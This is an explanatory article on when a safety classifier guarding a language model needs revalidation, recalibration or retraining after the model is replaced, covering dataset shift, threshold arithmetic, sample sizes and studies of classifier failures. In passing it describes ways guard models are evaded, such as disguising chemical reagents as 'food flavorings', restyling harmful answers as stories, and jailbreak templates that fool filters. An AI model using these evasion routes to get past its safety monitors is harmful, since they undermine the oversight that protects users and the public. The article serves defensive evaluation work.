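# When a safety classifier must be retrained because the model it guards has changed

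## What a safety classifier assumes about the model it guards

A safety classifier is a model that reads a language model's inputs or outputs and labels them harmful or harmless. Papers also call it a guard model or guardrail model. Companies run one because a language model's own training does not reliably stop it from answering dangerous requests, especially when a user words a request to get around that training (a jailbreak).

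A developer may replace a model without changing the safety classifier that guards it. The new model may write differently, produce harmful text more or less often, or produce things the old one could not. Whoever runs the system then has to decide whether the old classifier can still be used, and that depends on what assumptions about the old model were built into it.

### On the request, the answer or both

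In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), X is the user's request, R is the model's response and Y is the label. Prompt classification estimates P(Y | X), the probability of a label given the request. Response classification estimates P(Y | X, R), so it judges the response in the context of the request. Some products screen only requests or only responses, and a single classifier can score both in one call, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out.

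Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has used several of these arrangements. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts one classifier on the request and a second on the answer alone. The second produces a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word), and the system cuts the answer off as soon as a score passes a set limit. A classifier that reads only the answer can miss harmful content if attackers get the guarded model to disguise it, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. In the final version, a classifier that needs very little computing screens everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to one that needs more. The first classifier can raise many false alarms,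 because a false alarm at that stage uses some extra computing time but doesn't cause a refusal.

Replacing the guarded model directly changes the text a response classifier reads, because that model writes it. The change affects a request classifier only indirectly, if users start asking the new model for different things. A language model may also have written the response classifier's training examples. Sharma and colleagues, for example, had one write harmful and harmless answers from a list of rules, then varied the answers by translation and paraphrase.

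### From a score to a decision

Many of these classifiers are themselves language models that answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". As Liu and colleagues explain, the score comes from the raw numbers (logits) that the classifier assigns to the two words just before it answers. If these are z_safe and z_unsafe, then

P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)).

The system flags any item that scores at or above a threshold, and the share of items flagged at a given threshold depends on the data. Cunningham and colleagues chose their threshold so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations, but the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of Anthropic's production traffic.

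Suppose a classifier checks 100,000 answers, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| All | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful items it misses, here 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, here 990 of 99,000, or 1%. Some papers instead report specificity, the share of harmless items it does not flag, here 99%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 900 of 1,890, or about 48%. The F1 score, common in benchmarks, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.62.

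The classifier's operating point is its false-positive rate and true-positive rate at the chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless text. The operating points for all possible thresholds form a curve, and the area under it, the AUROC, equals the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has one of 0.5.

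AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can hide a failure at the threshold. If a new model raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same while many harmless items cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured something close to this in classifiers that read the guarded model's internal activations. In the worst of 18 comparisons before and after an update, the false-positive rate at the old threshold rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the comparisons.

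Calibration is a separate property again. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of the items it labels with 80% confidence, it should have labelled 80% correctly. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Liu and colleagues tested nine classifiers of that period. The best averages were 11.4% on responses and 14.4% on prompts, where anything above 10% usually counts as poor, and the common fault was overconfidence. So a score of 0.9 from such a classifier need not mean a 90% chance of harm, although the classifier may still rank items well. (Engineers also say "calibrate" when they mean choosing a threshold to hit a target rate, which is how Cunningham and colleagues use the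 word.)

These numbers alone can't determine which operating point is good enough, because that depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and the harm from a miss depends on what the guarded model can do. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries because misuse in that field could be catastrophic, though it knew that many legitimate users would suffer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* calls the deliberate blocking of probably harmless requests a "safety margin", and says the margin was much larger for this model than for any earlier launch. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026. The guarded model was the same before and after. Because a more capable successor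 can make a miss more harmful, it can also make an old operating point unacceptable even if every score stays the same.

### Four ways a new model can break the old classifier

A classifier is trained on examples, on the assumption that later items will resemble them. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any failure of this assumption, meaning that the joint distribution P(y, x) of labels y and inputs x differs between training and use. For a response classifier, x is the exchange and y is the correct label, which may differ from the classifier's output.

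In covariate shift the inputs change while the right label for any given input does not:

P_new(x) ≠ P_old(x), P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x).

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a program that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. This is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct labels for them do not. Similarly, a new model might give instructions for a weapon in a terse table where the old model wrote paragraphs. Both are harmful, but the old classifier may have learned to recognise only the paragraphs. It may also still work well, since covariate shift does not always make a classifier less accurate. When it does, the textbook's remedy is to retrain on the old labelled examples, weighting each example x by P_new(x) / P_old(x) so that those most like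 the new text count for more. This requires text from the new model but no new labels. The method fails if the new model produces text that had no chance of appearing in the old data, because P_old(x) is then zero.

Prior shift means that harmful outputs become rarer or commoner, while harmful outputs as a group look as they did before, and harmless ones too:

P_new(y) ≠ P_old(y), P_new(x | y) = P_old(x | y).

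The everyday example is medical diagnosis. A disease spreads or recedes, but it goes on causing the same symptoms.

In concept shift the right label itself changes:

P_new(y | x) ≠ P_old(y | x), P_new(x) = P_old(x).

An operator might decide that a laboratory protocol it used to allow is now harmful, because the successor model can help a novice carry it out. The same text then gets a different label, just as a patient with the same symptoms gets a different diagnosis after doctors revise the criteria for a mental illness. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this kind of change the hardest of the three. For an extreme case, such as a switch from separating cats and dogs to separating white and black animals, Dive into Deep Learning says there is little alternative to collecting new labels and training from scratch. When the definition changes slowly, a few more training steps on new data are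 usually enough.

This notation does not cover the remaining case, because the classifier cannot process the material at all. A text-only classifier cannot score a picture, so moving the threshold or better estimating how common harm is cannot help.

The same change can fit more than one category of shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for problems where the input determines the label, and prior shift for problems where the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. A safety label follows from the text and the policy, so strictly, a more cautious successor causes covariate shift. The textbook allows both descriptions when the input fully determines the label, and recommends prior-shift methods in that case because a label is much simpler to work with than a text. Replacing a model can also cause several shifts at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought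 simultaneous changes in P(x) and P(y | x) were impossible to solve. That seems too pessimistic for an operator who can label a fresh sample of the successor's output, but it shows why guessing the effect from old data is risky.

### What happens when harm becomes rarer

Prior shift is the one whose effect simple arithmetic can show. Write π for the share of outputs that are harmful, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate. Then

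precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)).

With a true-positive rate of 90%, a false-positive rate of 1% and π = 1%, this gives the 48% in the table. Suppose the successor refuses more of the dangerous requests, and only 0.1% of its answers are harmful. Among 100,000 answers, 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are correct, or about 8%, so a human reviewer who used to find a real case in about every second flag now finds one in about every twelve.

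The classifier has the same weights, threshold and two error rates as before, although it appears to have gotten worse. The system has become safer, because the number of harmful answers that slip through has fallen from 100 to 10. It blocks almost the same number of harmless answers as before. There may be nothing to fix if the operator blocks flagged answers automatically. If the operator pays people to read the flagged answers, there is a problem, but retraining is not the first thing to try.

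A simpler step is to correct the scores. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, uses Bayes' theorem to replace the old class rates with the new ones. The operator multiplies each item's odds of harm by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier gave an answer a 90% chance of being harmful when 1% of outputs were harmful. If only 0.1% are harmful now, the same answer has about a 47% chance. The operator can then raise the threshold to match. To get precision back to 48% without losing recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%. Raising the threshold will usually lower recall somewhat, and how much depends on how far apart the harmful and harmless scores lie.

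The same arithmetic makes benchmark figures a poor guide to live performance. According to Artificial Analysis, about 7% of the prompts in the test set of ToxicChat, a collection of real user requests, are toxic. At that rate the classifier above would have a precision of 87% and an F1 score of 0.89, but if only 0.1% of prompts were toxic, its F1 score would be 0.15.

The calculation assumes that the remaining harmful outputs are as easy to spot as the old ones, which may well be false. If the successor model refuses direct requests for harmful content, most of its remaining harmful outputs could come from jailbreaks. Those are harder to recognise, so the classifier's true-positive rate would fall as well. The only way to find out is to measure that rate on the successor's own outputs.

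### Revalidation, recalibration and retraining

To revalidate a classifier, the operator runs it unchanged on the successor model's data and computes its error rates again. Items known to be harmless are enough to measure the false-positive rate, but measuring the false-negative rate requires labelled harmful items, which are scarcer and more expensive to collect.

Recalibration changes the threshold or rescales the scores without changing what the classifier has learned. Shire and Kim reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts and no new labels, which brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons in the first phase of their study. Liu and colleagues tested temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant to make an overconfident classifier less confident. It does not change which of the two labels gets the higher score.

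Retraining changes the classifier's weights using new labelled data, and can improve its curve of operating points on the successor's data. A new threshold only selects another point on the existing curve. If an operator can tolerate a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 10%, a new threshold is enough as long as some point on that curve meets both limits. If no point does, every threshold will either flag too much harmless content or miss too much harmful content.

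A model change requires retraining the classifier only when no simpler fix restores acceptable error rates. Simpler fixes include a new threshold, corrected scores and, for classifiers that read a written policy each time they run, a new policy text. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), a study of classifiers that work on embeddings (the numerical representations a model makes of text), goes further and urges operators to treat retraining as mandatory after every model update. That precaution is defensible for classifiers that use the model's own embeddings, because an update can change these without visibly changing the text. The case for retraining every time is weaker for a classifier that reads the text itself, and revalidating it on the new model's output is a better first step because it takes less work.

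## Testing the old classifier on the new model's text

In the simplest kind of model change, a different model writes the answers, but users' requests and the operator's policy stay the same. To revalidate a response classifier after such a change, the operator can send the same requests to both models and compare the classifier's errors on the two sets of answers. This test is expensive to do well, and most published evidence comes from weaker versions of it.

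### The replay test

The operator sends each request to the old model and to the successor under the same settings. People label every answer against the written policy, ideally without knowing which model wrote it or how the classifier scored it. The operator then runs the unchanged classifier on all the answers and computes its error rates for each model. Separate error rates for each harm category are useful because the classifier may be worse at recognising weapons instructions from the successor but better at recognising harassment, and still have the same overall error rate as before.

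The test should use requests that were not in the classifier's training data. Otherwise the classifier may have already seen the old model's answers to them, and it will seem to do worse on the new model's answers even if those are no harder to classify. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) avoided a similar problem by keeping all sixteen models' answers to a question on the same side of the split between training and test data. Familiar requests may greatly inflate a classifier's accuracy. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that the best of ten classifiers judged 91.0% of prompts from public datasets correctly, but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. Some of that gap must come from the new prompts being harder, since most of them disguised a harmful request as research or business.

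Attacks need some care too, because a jailbreak that worked on the old model may fail on the new one. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) deals with this by replaying old attacks on newer models and new attacks on older ones. One language model judged all the answers in that study, so a change in the judge's errors would look like a change in the models' safety. An operator testing the classifier needs labels from people.

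Those labels have to describe the responses. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), human labellers marked prompts harmful in 17.1% of 5,000 decisions, but marked responses harmful in only 2.9% of the matching decisions. An automated grader in the same study disagreed with the human labels on responses in only 329 cases, but it missed 76 of the 146 cases (52%) that the labellers had marked harmful.

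The same point applies to theoretical guarantees. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) shows how to guarantee a bound on a safety judge's performance, but each guarantee holds only for a particular mix of prompts and a particular model writing the responses. If another model writes the responses, the guarantee no longer applies, and a new one requires a labelled sample of that model's text.

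Monitoring the classifier in production takes less work than labelling, but it doesn't directly measure the error rate. As *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 80% is invisible until somebody supplies correct labels. That paper's monitor raises an alarm when the distribution of scores changes. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, instead use the classifier's internal representations to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong, and treat those estimates as a warning. Either kind of alarm is a good reason to run the replay test, but neither can replace it, since scores may shift when errors haven't increased, or barely shift when they have.

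### How many harmful answers the test needs

What limits the test is the number of harmful answers the operator can collect. Say the classifier missed 10% of the old model's harmful answers, and the operator wants to notice if it now misses 15%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of harmful answers needed from each model:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

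Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false-negative rates. At a significance level of 5% (the risk of finding a difference when there is none), z_α/2 is 1.96. At a power of 80% (the chance of detecting a real difference of this size), z_β is 0.84. This gives

n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680.

To test the classifier separately on each of ten harm categories, an operator needs about 680 harmful answers per category from each model. Ten tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Dividing the significance level by ten corrects for this but raises the requirement to about 1,160 answers per category from each model. An operator will probably have to test only the few categories where a miss would do the most damage.

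The formula treats the two samples as unpaired, even though both models received the same requests. A paired comparison is possible where both models gave a harmful answer to the same request. Young uses McNemar's test for this kind of data. It ignores the cases where the classifier was right both times or wrong both times, and computes

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

where b is the number of requests for which the classifier missed only the successor's answer and c the number for which it missed only the old model's. If the classifier tends to miss the same requests each time, pairing saves a lot of labelling. With 7% of pairs missed on both sides, about 340 pairs would be enough to tell 10% from 15%.

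A paired test needs prompts that both the old and the new model answer harmfully, and these are rare. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared seven models on the same prompts and found 509 that drew a harmful answer from at least one model. Exactly one model answered harmfully on 159 of these, and all seven did on only 18. A paired test also excludes every request that only the new model answers harmfully. Operators should worry about those cases most, so the figure from an unpaired test is safer to plan with.

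A small test will rarely find a significant difference even if the classifier has become worse, so finding none does not show that it still works. It is better to set a tolerance in advance, say a rise of 5 percentage points in the miss rate, and keep the classifier only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the rise is below that tolerance. If the true miss rate is 10% for both models, the classifier has an 80% chance of passing this check with about 450 harmful answers from each model.

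The false-positive rate is much easier to test. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 harmless answers per model, and harmless answers are plentiful.

### Why harmful answers are hard to collect

A successor that refuses more dangerous requests produces fewer harmful answers on which to test the old classifier. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* reports harmful answer rates of 1.5% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 3.1% for a smaller Qwen model, and 5.55% on average for the Gemma family. A bigger model isn't always safer, since the largest Gemma had the highest rate in its family. At these rates, an operator who labels a random sample must read many harmless answers to find the harmful ones.

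| False-negative rates to tell apart | Harmful answers per model | Answers to label if 5.55% are harmful | Answers to label if 1.5% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 3,600 | 13,300 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 12,300 | 45,300 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,840 | 69,200 | 256,000 |

The operator can reduce the work of testing by using only requests that are likely to draw out harm, such as known jailbreaks, but the false-negative rate then applies to those requests and not to ordinary traffic. Sampling several answers to each request also helps, but less than the number of answers suggests, because answers to the same request resemble one another. With five answers per request and a correlation of 0.5 between the classifier's errors on them, 680 answers provide only as much information as about 230 independent ones.

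A better method is to screen the answers with a second classifier, label everything it flags, and also label a random sample of what it passes. If it passes 48,000 answers and people label 3,000 of them, each harmful answer they find counts as 16 in the estimate. The estimate is noisier than one from 51,000 labels, but it isn't biased. Skipping the random sample would save more money, but the operator would then never see the harmful answers that the second classifier misses.

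Labellers' mistakes matter more as harmful answers get rarer. The two human annotators in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* agreed on 92.57% of items, and one was stricter than the other. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.664, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of harmful answers and flags 1% of harmless ones, while the labellers find every harmful answer but also mark 0.5% of the harmless ones as harmful. The classifier passes nearly all of those wrongly marked answers, and each one counts as a miss. If 5% of the old model's answers are really harmful, the measured false-negative rate is about 18%. If only 1% of the new model's answers are, the measured rate is about 39%, even though the classifier's true rate is still 10%. A second person should therefore check every answer that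 the first labeller marks as harmful, for both models.

### Evidence from answers by different models

Liu and colleagues, whose measurements of calibration came up earlier, also tested how nine classifiers handled answers from ten open models, including Llama 2, Vicuna and Zephyr. They took human-labelled answers to jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and attacks, and grouped them by the model that wrote them. The F1 scores varied widely. These are the results for seven of the nine classifiers:

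| Classifier | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 44.4 (Llama 2) | 74.6 (Koala) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.0 (Llama 2) | 91.2 (Starling) |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 31.2 (Llama 2) | 89.3 (Zephyr) |
| MD-Judge | 55.6 (Llama 2) | 92.6 (Zephyr) |
| HarmBench-Llama | 70.6 (Llama 2) | 100.0 (Qwen) |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 80.0 (Llama 2) | 100.0 (Qwen) |
| WildGuard | 80.0 (Llama 2) | 94.5 (Zephyr) |

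Liu and colleagues suggest that classifiers transfer badly when they are trained on one model's answers. Meta trained Llama Guard on answers from its own Llama models, and NVIDIA trained Aegis-Guard on answers from Mistral. The HarmBench classifiers and WildGuard were trained on a more varied set and did better. This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit the table very well. If familiarity with a model's text mattered most, Llama Guard should have done relatively well on Llama 2, but it did worst there. The HarmBench classifiers also had an advantage, because the test answers came from a validation set that HarmBench's developers had used to build those classifiers.

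The groups are also very small, with 69 answers from Llama 2, 37 from Starling and 33 from Zephyr, and only some of these were harmful. If a classifier misses 2 of 20 harmful answers, the 95% confidence interval for its false-negative rate is about 1% to 32%.

Differences in how common harmful answers are could also explain much of the spread, since F1 falls as harm gets rarer. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.90 if half the answers are harmful, but 0.64 if a tenth are. That drop, with no change in error rates, is as large as most of the gap between Llama Guard 3's best and worst scores. Eight of the nine classifiers scored lowest on Llama 2, which suggests that something about its answers was responsible. Llama 2 may well have refused more often. Liu and colleagues report how many answers each model contributed but not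 how many were harmful, so we can't separate the two explanations. Their study is a good reason to revalidate a classifier when the model changes, but it isn't evidence that a new model usually makes one fail.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) covers far more answers but a narrower question. It studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the user's request before the model answers. Eight models produced 54,179 answers to 6,795 harmful requests, each request with five Wikipedia passages attached. Five classifiers then judged every answer twice, once with the original request and once with the request plus its passages. The verdict should have been the same both times because the answer was identical, but it flipped in 8.4% of cases on average.

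The flip rate depended on which model had written the answer, and the models that produced the most flips differed between classifiers. Answers from Gemma 7B produced the fewest flips for Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4, but the most for GPT-oss-20B, an OpenAI model prompted to act as a classifier. So an operator can't rely on one classifier's flip rate on a new model's answers to predict another's, even when the answers are the same.

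A flip may correct a wrong verdict or introduce an error. She and colleagues checked 200 flips by hand and found that 63.5% replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. They did not break this figure down by the model that wrote the answer, so the comparison between models shows how stable the verdicts were but not how often they were right.

Stable verdicts can also mean that the classifier is judging the request when it should be judging the answer. Llama Guard 3 did this in a test by Liu and colleagues. When they replaced the model's answer with a blank space, it gave an average probability of 63% to "safe" if the request was safe and 16% if it was unsafe. A classifier like this will give much the same verdicts whichever model writes the answers, so it will pass a test that only counts changed verdicts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) checks for this problem by attaching the same safe answer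 to a safe request and then to an unsafe one. Across 250 such pairs, the share of answers that the classifier LLaDA-Guard labelled unsafe differed by 6 percentage points between the safe and unsafe requests. An operator can run this check without any harmful answers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports the most pessimistic results. The study ran five kinds of attack on four models (Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B), using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. It compared 6,642 human labels with the verdicts of four automated judges, including Llama Guard 3 and a HarmBench classifier. Comparisons between models and attacks used a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right half the time. Many of the judges did little better. On answers to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the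 time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B. A new threshold would not have helped much. The AUROC of another judge, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 on Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the attack.

These figures come from a sample of difficult answers, so they do not mean that a classifier will be wrong about half of an operator's traffic. Labelling every answer would have cost too much, so people labelled only those that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. That removed the plain refusals, which make up most answers to harmful requests and which almost any classifier passes correctly. The harmless answers that remained were ones StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. If such difficult answers make up 5% of traffic, a classifier that is right on 55% of them and 99% of all others will be right about 97% of the time overall.

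The selection does not explain missed harm in the same way. StrongREJECT had caught the harmful answers in the sample, so if anything they should have been easier to detect than the average harmful answer. But accuracy combines misses and false alarms, and the headline results don't show how much each contributed. Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of harm. The labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model partly complied, even when its instructions would not have worked, and not all four judges followed that rule.

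Changing the model made some difference in the study, with answers from smaller models slightly harder to judge than answers from larger ones. The gap between 45% and 58% is less reliable than it looks. The balanced subset has about 137 answers for each combination of model and attack, so a 13-point difference is only just larger than chance would easily produce. The researchers also chose this gap as an example from many combinations.

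Schwinn and colleagues found that, for several of the harmful requests, their judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. This is a reason for caution about replacing human labellers with a panel of classifiers.

### From a model to its successor

None of these studies compares a model with the one that replaced it. Jeon and colleagues, at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, set out to do something closer to this. They trained small, fast classifiers on 563,216 pairs of prompts and answers from 16 models, using the majority vote of seven automated judges as the label. They then tested the classifiers on 42,899 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS 120B. According to the paper, this tests "model shift" because the test set includes answers from frontier models released after the training data was assembled. The false-negative rate was 42.2%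 for the smaller classifier (150 million parameters), 14.6% for the larger one (400 million) and 65.8% for Llama Guard 4.

These figures are not error rates on a new model's text. Half of the test models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are also on the paper's list of training models. The test prompts came from different datasets than the training prompts, so the requests changed along with the models. Jeon and colleagues also took the labels from the two benchmarks that supplied the prompts, so the labels describe the prompts rather than the answers. If a model refuses a harmful request and the classifier correctly passes the refusal, that counts as a miss.

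Even that description is hard to reconcile with the results. The smaller classifier flagged 4.79% of answers, with a precision of 0.519 and a recall of 0.578, which implies that about 4.3% of the test items counted as harmful. But the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, one of the benchmarks, alone make up 7% of the 1,400 source prompts, so it is unclear what the false-negative rates measure.

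The training data would allow a better experiment. Seven of the sixteen models date from before 2025 and nine from 2025 or later, and all sixteen answered the same questions for most of the data. Researchers could train a classifier on the older models' answers and test it on the newer models' answers, using questions held out from training and human labels for a sample of the answers.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight automated evaluators with human labels on 1,040 answers from Llama 2 and its successor, Llama 3. The answers were responses to GCG, an attack that adds a computer-optimised string of characters to a request. Human labellers found 48 harmful answers, 4.2% of those from Llama 2 and 5.0% of those from Llama 3. Llama Guard 3 missed 3 of the 48 and wrongly flagged 20 harmless answers, while the HarmBench classifier missed 21 and wrongly flagged 6. These counts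 combine the two models, so they don't show whether any evaluator got worse on Llama 3. Even separate counts could reliably reveal only a very large change, such as a rise in the false-negative rate from 10% to over 40%, because each model gave only about 24 harmful answers.

No published study appears to follow one classifier from a model to its direct successor and report its errors on each against human labels. AI companies may well run such tests privately. Suitable models are publicly available. The eight in She and colleagues' study include Llama 3 8B and its successor Llama 3.1 8B, as well as two consecutive versions of Mistral 7B. Until someone labels the answers from such models, there is no good estimate of how often an ordinary model update makes a text classifier less accurate. The existing results show large differences between models, but they come mostly from small samples,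 unusually difficult answers or models from different developers. An update to the same model might change its text much less, or might change it more if the developer has altered how the model refuses or how long it reasons.

### How the system's refusal rate can hide a failing classifier

An operator who lacks a labelled sample may be tempted to look at the whole system instead, and check what share of harmful requests it stops. That number can improve while the classifier fails. Imagine 1,000 harmful requests sent to a system before and after a model change:

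| | Old model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the model refuses | 700 | 950 |
| Harmful answers the model writes | 300 | 50 |
| Harmful answers the classifier blocks | 270 | 25 |
| Harmful answers that reach the user | 30 | 25 |
| Share of requests the system stops | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Classifier's false-negative rate | 10% | 50% |

The system is slightly safer against these requests. But the classifier is meant for cases where the model's own training fails. If attackers find a jailbreak that makes the successor write 300 harmful answers again, 150 of them will get through, compared with 30 under the old model.

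Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured how misleading it can be to count a classifier's blocks and a model's refusals together. They placed a classifier in front of a model, where it either blocked a request with a fixed message or passed it on. The fixed message let them tell the classifier's blocks from the model's own refusals. Their main comparison used the text classifier WildGuard, two open models and 100 prompts per condition. When WildGuard read the attacks as an attacker would send them, it blocked 28 to 30 and the models refused another 34 to 44, so WildGuard accounted for 41% to 45% of the combined total. It accounted for none when the harmful text was in an image, which it could not read, and for 99% when the researchers showed it the plain request behind a disguised attack.

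Two systems can refuse similar numbers of harmful requests even if their classifiers perform very differently. In one comparison, a system with a classifier that could read images refused 100 of 100 harmful requests, and a system with a text-only classifier refused 91. The first classifier blocked 99 of the requests. The text-only classifier blocked none, so all 91 refusals came from the model.

Zhang and colleagues changed what the classifier could read but did not replace the model, so applying their result to a model change is an inference. Their result also needs adjusting for a response classifier, which acts after the model instead of before it. If the successor refuses more, fewer harmful answers are left to block, so the classifier's share of refusals falls even if it works perfectly. In the example above, the share falls from 28% to under 3%, but a classifier that caught all 50 harmful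 answers would still have a share of only 5%. The proportion of harmful answers the classifier catches is a better measure to track. To calculate it, the operator has to store each answer as the model wrote it, including those that are blocked, together with the classifier's score.

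## Changes in writing style, refusals and language

If a classifier makes more errors on a new model's answers than on the old model's, the answers differ in some way, though not necessarily in content. The new model may word the same harmful instructions differently, give partial help where the old one refused, or answer in another language.

### How style comes to stand in for harm

A classifier learns whatever separates harmful from harmless examples in its training data, including features that have nothing to do with harm. For example, harmful answers in that data may open with "Sure, here is" and continue with a long numbered list, while most harmless answers to similar requests are short apologies. A classifier that relies on the opening phrase will then score well on test data from the same source.

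Suppose 80% of the harmful training answers open with that phrase, but only 5% of the harmless ones do. By Bayes' theorem, the phrase multiplies the odds of harm by 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, and its absence multiplies them by 0.20 / 0.95 ≈ 0.21. If an answer's content alone gives odds of 2 to 1 that it is harmful, the odds become 32 to 1 with the phrase, a probability of 97%, and 0.42 to 1 without it, or 30%. A classifier with a threshold of 50% would flag the first version and pass the second, though both give the user the same information. If the successor drops the phrase, all its harmful answers become harder to catch. If it starts opening harmless answers with the phrase, one whose content gives odds of 1 to 10 rises to 1.6 to 1, or 62%, and is wrongly flagged.

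Disclaimers, headings and length can have the same effect. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a multilingual classifier on longer texts. Two commercial tools each beat it on a benchmark of short prompts, and the researchers suspect that the difference in length contributed.

The way developers collect data can create these false clues. Models with safety training rarely write harmful answers, so the Qwen Team at Alibaba had base models, which lack that training, write many of them (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). A classifier trained on these answers could partly learn to tell base models from finished ones. For prompts, the team guarded against this sort of shortcut by pairing "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not treat the word "make" as evidence of harm.

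*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a forum post about a test of several commercial filters, reports this failure. The filters flagged every question inside a known jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, but often passed a direct question about how to make a bomb.

Classifiers seem to rely heavily on how an answer begins. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* fine-tuned five classifiers on full answers and then showed them only the first part of each answer. For four of the five, most of the improvement over seeing the prompt alone came from the first 10% of the answer. Relying on the opening is reasonable when the first words show whether the model has refused, but it becomes a weakness if the successor begins every answer with a cautious paragraph, whatever follows.

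### What restyling does to the error rates

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, changed the style of answers while keeping their meaning. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from a dataset with human labels and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet-point list, in a formal news tone, and as a story. A human annotator then labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels, and agreed with them in 99% to 100% of cases. Four classifiers judged every version. Their false-negative rates were:

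| Classifier | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

With 50 harmful answers, each additional miss raises the miss rate by two percentage points. The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the original answers and 18 of the stories. In a paired test, chance alone is unlikely to produce that difference, however the two sets of misses overlap. WildGuard missed 1 of the original answers and 6 of the stories, a difference that could still be due to chance.

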